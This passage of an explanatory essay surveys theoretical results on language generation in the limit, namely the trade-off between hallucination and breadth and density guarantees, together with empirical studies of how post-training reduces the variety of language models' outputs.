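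The adversary succeeds because valid strings alone never show where a language stops. If the training data also included invalid strings, labelled as such, a learner told that 0 is valid and −1 is not would immediately know where the language stops. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that with both kinds of example, a model can achieve consistency and breadth together for every countable collection. They see this as evidence that human feedback in post-training can reduce hallucination without causing mode collapse.

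The theorem only partly supports that hope. It builds on a result of Gold's that assumes the labelled examples eventually cover every string, but people rate only a tiny fraction of what a model might write. If a label marks 3 July as the wrong birthday for a stranger, 364 dates are still possible. Letting the algorithm query whether particular strings are valid also has limits. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) describes a collection for which an algorithm can learn to generate valid strings but can't certify its output even with such queries.

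### Covering half instead of everything

Full breadth is a demanding standard because missing a single string counts as failure. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) instead measure breadth as a share. They list the strings of K in a fixed order and take the fraction of the first N that the algorithm ever produces. The lower density is the highest level that this fraction stays at or above, apart from arbitrarily small dips, once N is large enough. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) points out that the order matters because it determines which strings count as early or important.

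Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that eventually makes no errors and always reaches a lower density of at least 1/8. Their *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) raised this to 1/2. That is the best possible guarantee because strings the adversary has already revealed don't count, and an adversary who takes every other turn can reveal about half the strings in K first, even if the algorithm knows that K is the target. If the adversary reveals only part of K, and that part has a lower density of α, an algorithm can still guarantee α/2. This setting is closer to real training, where the text never contains every true statement.

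These results don't contradict the impossibility theorem. Full breadth concerns what a generator could produce if training stopped at a given moment, while density counts everything it produces over an endless game. With the integers, a cautious algorithm avoids numbers below the smallest one revealed, but that smallest number keeps falling. In the long run, the algorithm can cover half of the integers without ever being able to produce all of them at once.

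Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, show that this patience can reduce breadth when strings have deadlines. They count the i-th string in the order only if it appears by step D(i). For some collections, any generator that eventually stops making errors has lower density zero under this rule, whatever the deadlines. The adversary can reveal strings from a sparse part of K for a very long time. The generator must either wait for proof before it goes outside that part and miss its deadlines, or go outside early and sometimes be wrong.

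If the error rate only has to fall towards zero, a density of 1/2 is possible again, provided the deadline D(i) grows faster than linearly in i. The required error rate is on the order of D⁻¹(t)/t, where D⁻¹(t) is roughly the number of strings whose deadlines have passed by step t. With D(i) = i², this is about 1/√t, or 0.1 per cent after a million steps. Ganju and colleagues come closer than the other theorists discussed here to proving that breadth requires errors, but in their model the required error rate falls towards zero.

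The table lists what is possible for every countable collection.

| Errors allowed | Breadth required | Training examples | Always possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many | Endless new valid strings | Valid only | Yes |
| Finitely many | Every unseen valid string | Valid only | No |
| Finitely many | Every unseen valid string | Valid and invalid | Yes |
| Finitely many | Half of K in the long run | Valid only | Yes |
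| Finitely many | Any positive share of K by a deadline | Valid only | No |
| A rate that falls to zero | Half of K by a faster-than-proportional deadline | Valid only | Yes |

Allowing more errors doesn't always increase breadth, and the trade-off between validity and breadth differs from one collection to another. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) study collections too large for any list to contain. For some of these, an algorithm can't succeed unless it is allowed to keep making errors forever, and for every error rate there is a collection that requires at least that rate. But for every density α up to 1/2, there are also collections for which no generator can achieve a density above α, however often it errs.

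An overall share can also hide gaps, since a generator might cover half of all valid strings while neglecting a whole topic or style. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) place strings at points on a line or in a higher-dimensional space and require good coverage in every sufficiently large region. On a line, the best coverage a generator can guarantee for a target can be anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on the other candidates. In two or more dimensions, doing as well as possible on one target may require doing worse on another, so the generator's designer must choose which targets to favour.

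### Possible outputs and actual error rates

The impossibility theorem concerns which strings a generator can produce, not how often it produces them. A model trained on cross-entropy loss gives every string some probability, so if it samples from its full distribution, it has perfect breadth but fails consistency. It would fail whether it stated a falsehood in half of its responses or in one in a billion. Kalai and Vempala's bound for facts seen only once gives an error rate, but it needs assumptions about the data that the game does not require.

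The positive results are just as far from practice. An algorithm could make a trillion errors before its last one and still win Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game. The negative results require only one adversary and one target that defeat the generator, and web text doesn't come from an adversary who watches the model and chooses each sentence to mislead it. Most of this research also assumes unlimited computation. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) drops that assumption and finds trade-offs between breadth and memory. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) replaces guarantees in the limit with probabilistic ones. It measures breadth as the chance that the generator can produce a randomly chosen valid string, and it tolerates a small amount of invalid output.

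Breadth is also different from creative value. A generator that could state everyone's birthday would gain much breadth without being original, while the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, despite their creative value, added only two strings to the valid ones that anyone had produced. A collapsed generator in the game still produces new strings, though only of a few safe kinds, because the rules require every winning output to be new. This differs from Mukherjee and Chang's account, in which a model that avoids falsehood ends up reciting its training text.

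Abstention fits the game better. Suppose the candidate languages differ only in which of 365 dates they give for X's birthday. A generator can stay valid by never stating a date, but then it leaves out the one true sentence that gives the birthday. In the game, the adversary must eventually reveal that sentence, whereas in real life nobody has to publish X's birthday.

### Variety lost in post-training

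A more ordinary problem with deployed models is that they give similar responses to requests with many good answers. Kirk and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on human feedback reduces the variety of a model's output. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes their finding as a trade-off between variety and how well the output matches what people want. It also reports that adding a reward for curiosity increased variety at comparable quality, so the trade-off isn't fixed. Other studies, summarised in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026), found less variety in wording, sentence structure, meaning and concepts after training on preferences than after fine-tuning on examples.

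*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three lines of the open Olmo 3 models through post-training to find the stage at which their outputs lose variety. It compared 13 models on 15 tasks, using four measures of variety. Two of the lines used the same sequence of training methods but different data, and they lost variety differently, so the training data matters as well as the method. The loss was in the models' parameters and did not come from writing out reasoning before an answer.

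Rewarding correct answers can have a similar effect. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted the different final answers that models gave to reasoning problems during reinforcement learning. As the models concentrated on successful answers to problems they had solved, they also gave fewer different answers to problems they still had not solved.

Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues argue in *Roll the Dice & Look Before You Leap* (2025) that next-token training may itself limit variety. They gave models artificial tasks with many right answers, such as finding connected items in a hidden network, and counted only outputs that were valid, distinct and absent from the training data. Diffusion models and models trained to predict several tokens at once both scored higher than next-token models. Invalid outputs didn't count, so the higher scores can't have come from producing more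 varied but invalid answers. However, the tasks were much simpler than writing a story or a proof.

### Similar answers from different models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar responses were within and between models. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, chose 100 of them, and sampled 50 responses to each request from each of more than 70 models. They used a separate program to turn each response into a list of numbers, then scored the similarity between pairs of responses, with 1 as the maximum. For 79 per cent of model-request pairs, the average similarity between a model's own responses was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a page about success and wealth.

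Jiang and colleagues also tried a sampling method designed to increase variety, at a temperature of 2. It reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61 per cent of response pairs still scored above 0.8.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores are hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for responses to unrelated requests, which share no topic or format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same request, and 20 to 32 per cent of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness remains unexplained. Neither paper collected responses from people, so their data can't show whether the models are less varied than human writers.

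In one of the original examples, Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time and saw two main clusters of responses, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues put almost the same request to 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the 750 responses, while a weaver appeared in 13.6 per cent, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Many of the rarer comparisons came from responses that offered several metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 responses that settled on one, a river appeared in 85 per cent.

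This is strong concentration, though time was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested. Changing the prompt reliably increased variety. In that respect, the models resemble a generator that could produce many valid strings but rarely does, which is a different failure from the one in the theorems.

### Whether fewer falsehoods cost variety

The most direct test is Banerjee and colleagues' comparison of three methods for reducing hallucination. Only one, Decoding by Contrasting Layers, mostly reduced originality. To find out why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether it would write an original program, and the early layers were the most informative. Decoding by Contrasting Layers subtracts predictions made in an early layer, so one hypothesis is that it removes some of what makes the output original. If so, the loss comes from how the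 method works and not from greater accuracy.

The evidence from post-training doesn't show that developers have traded variety for truth either. Hallucination rates have fallen since the early models, and post-training has reduced variety, but the two changes don't always occur together. In Naboulsi's study of citations, post-training greatly increased fabrication. A model can also be consistently wrong, for example by giving the same false birthday every time.

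Withholding doubtful answers reduces breadth more clearly. Kalai and colleagues' consistency check, for instance, removed some of GPT-5's correct answers along with the wrong ones. This is a literal loss of breadth, because the system no longer makes those true statements. A model that could better distinguish its sound answers from its doubtful ones would lose fewer correct ones.
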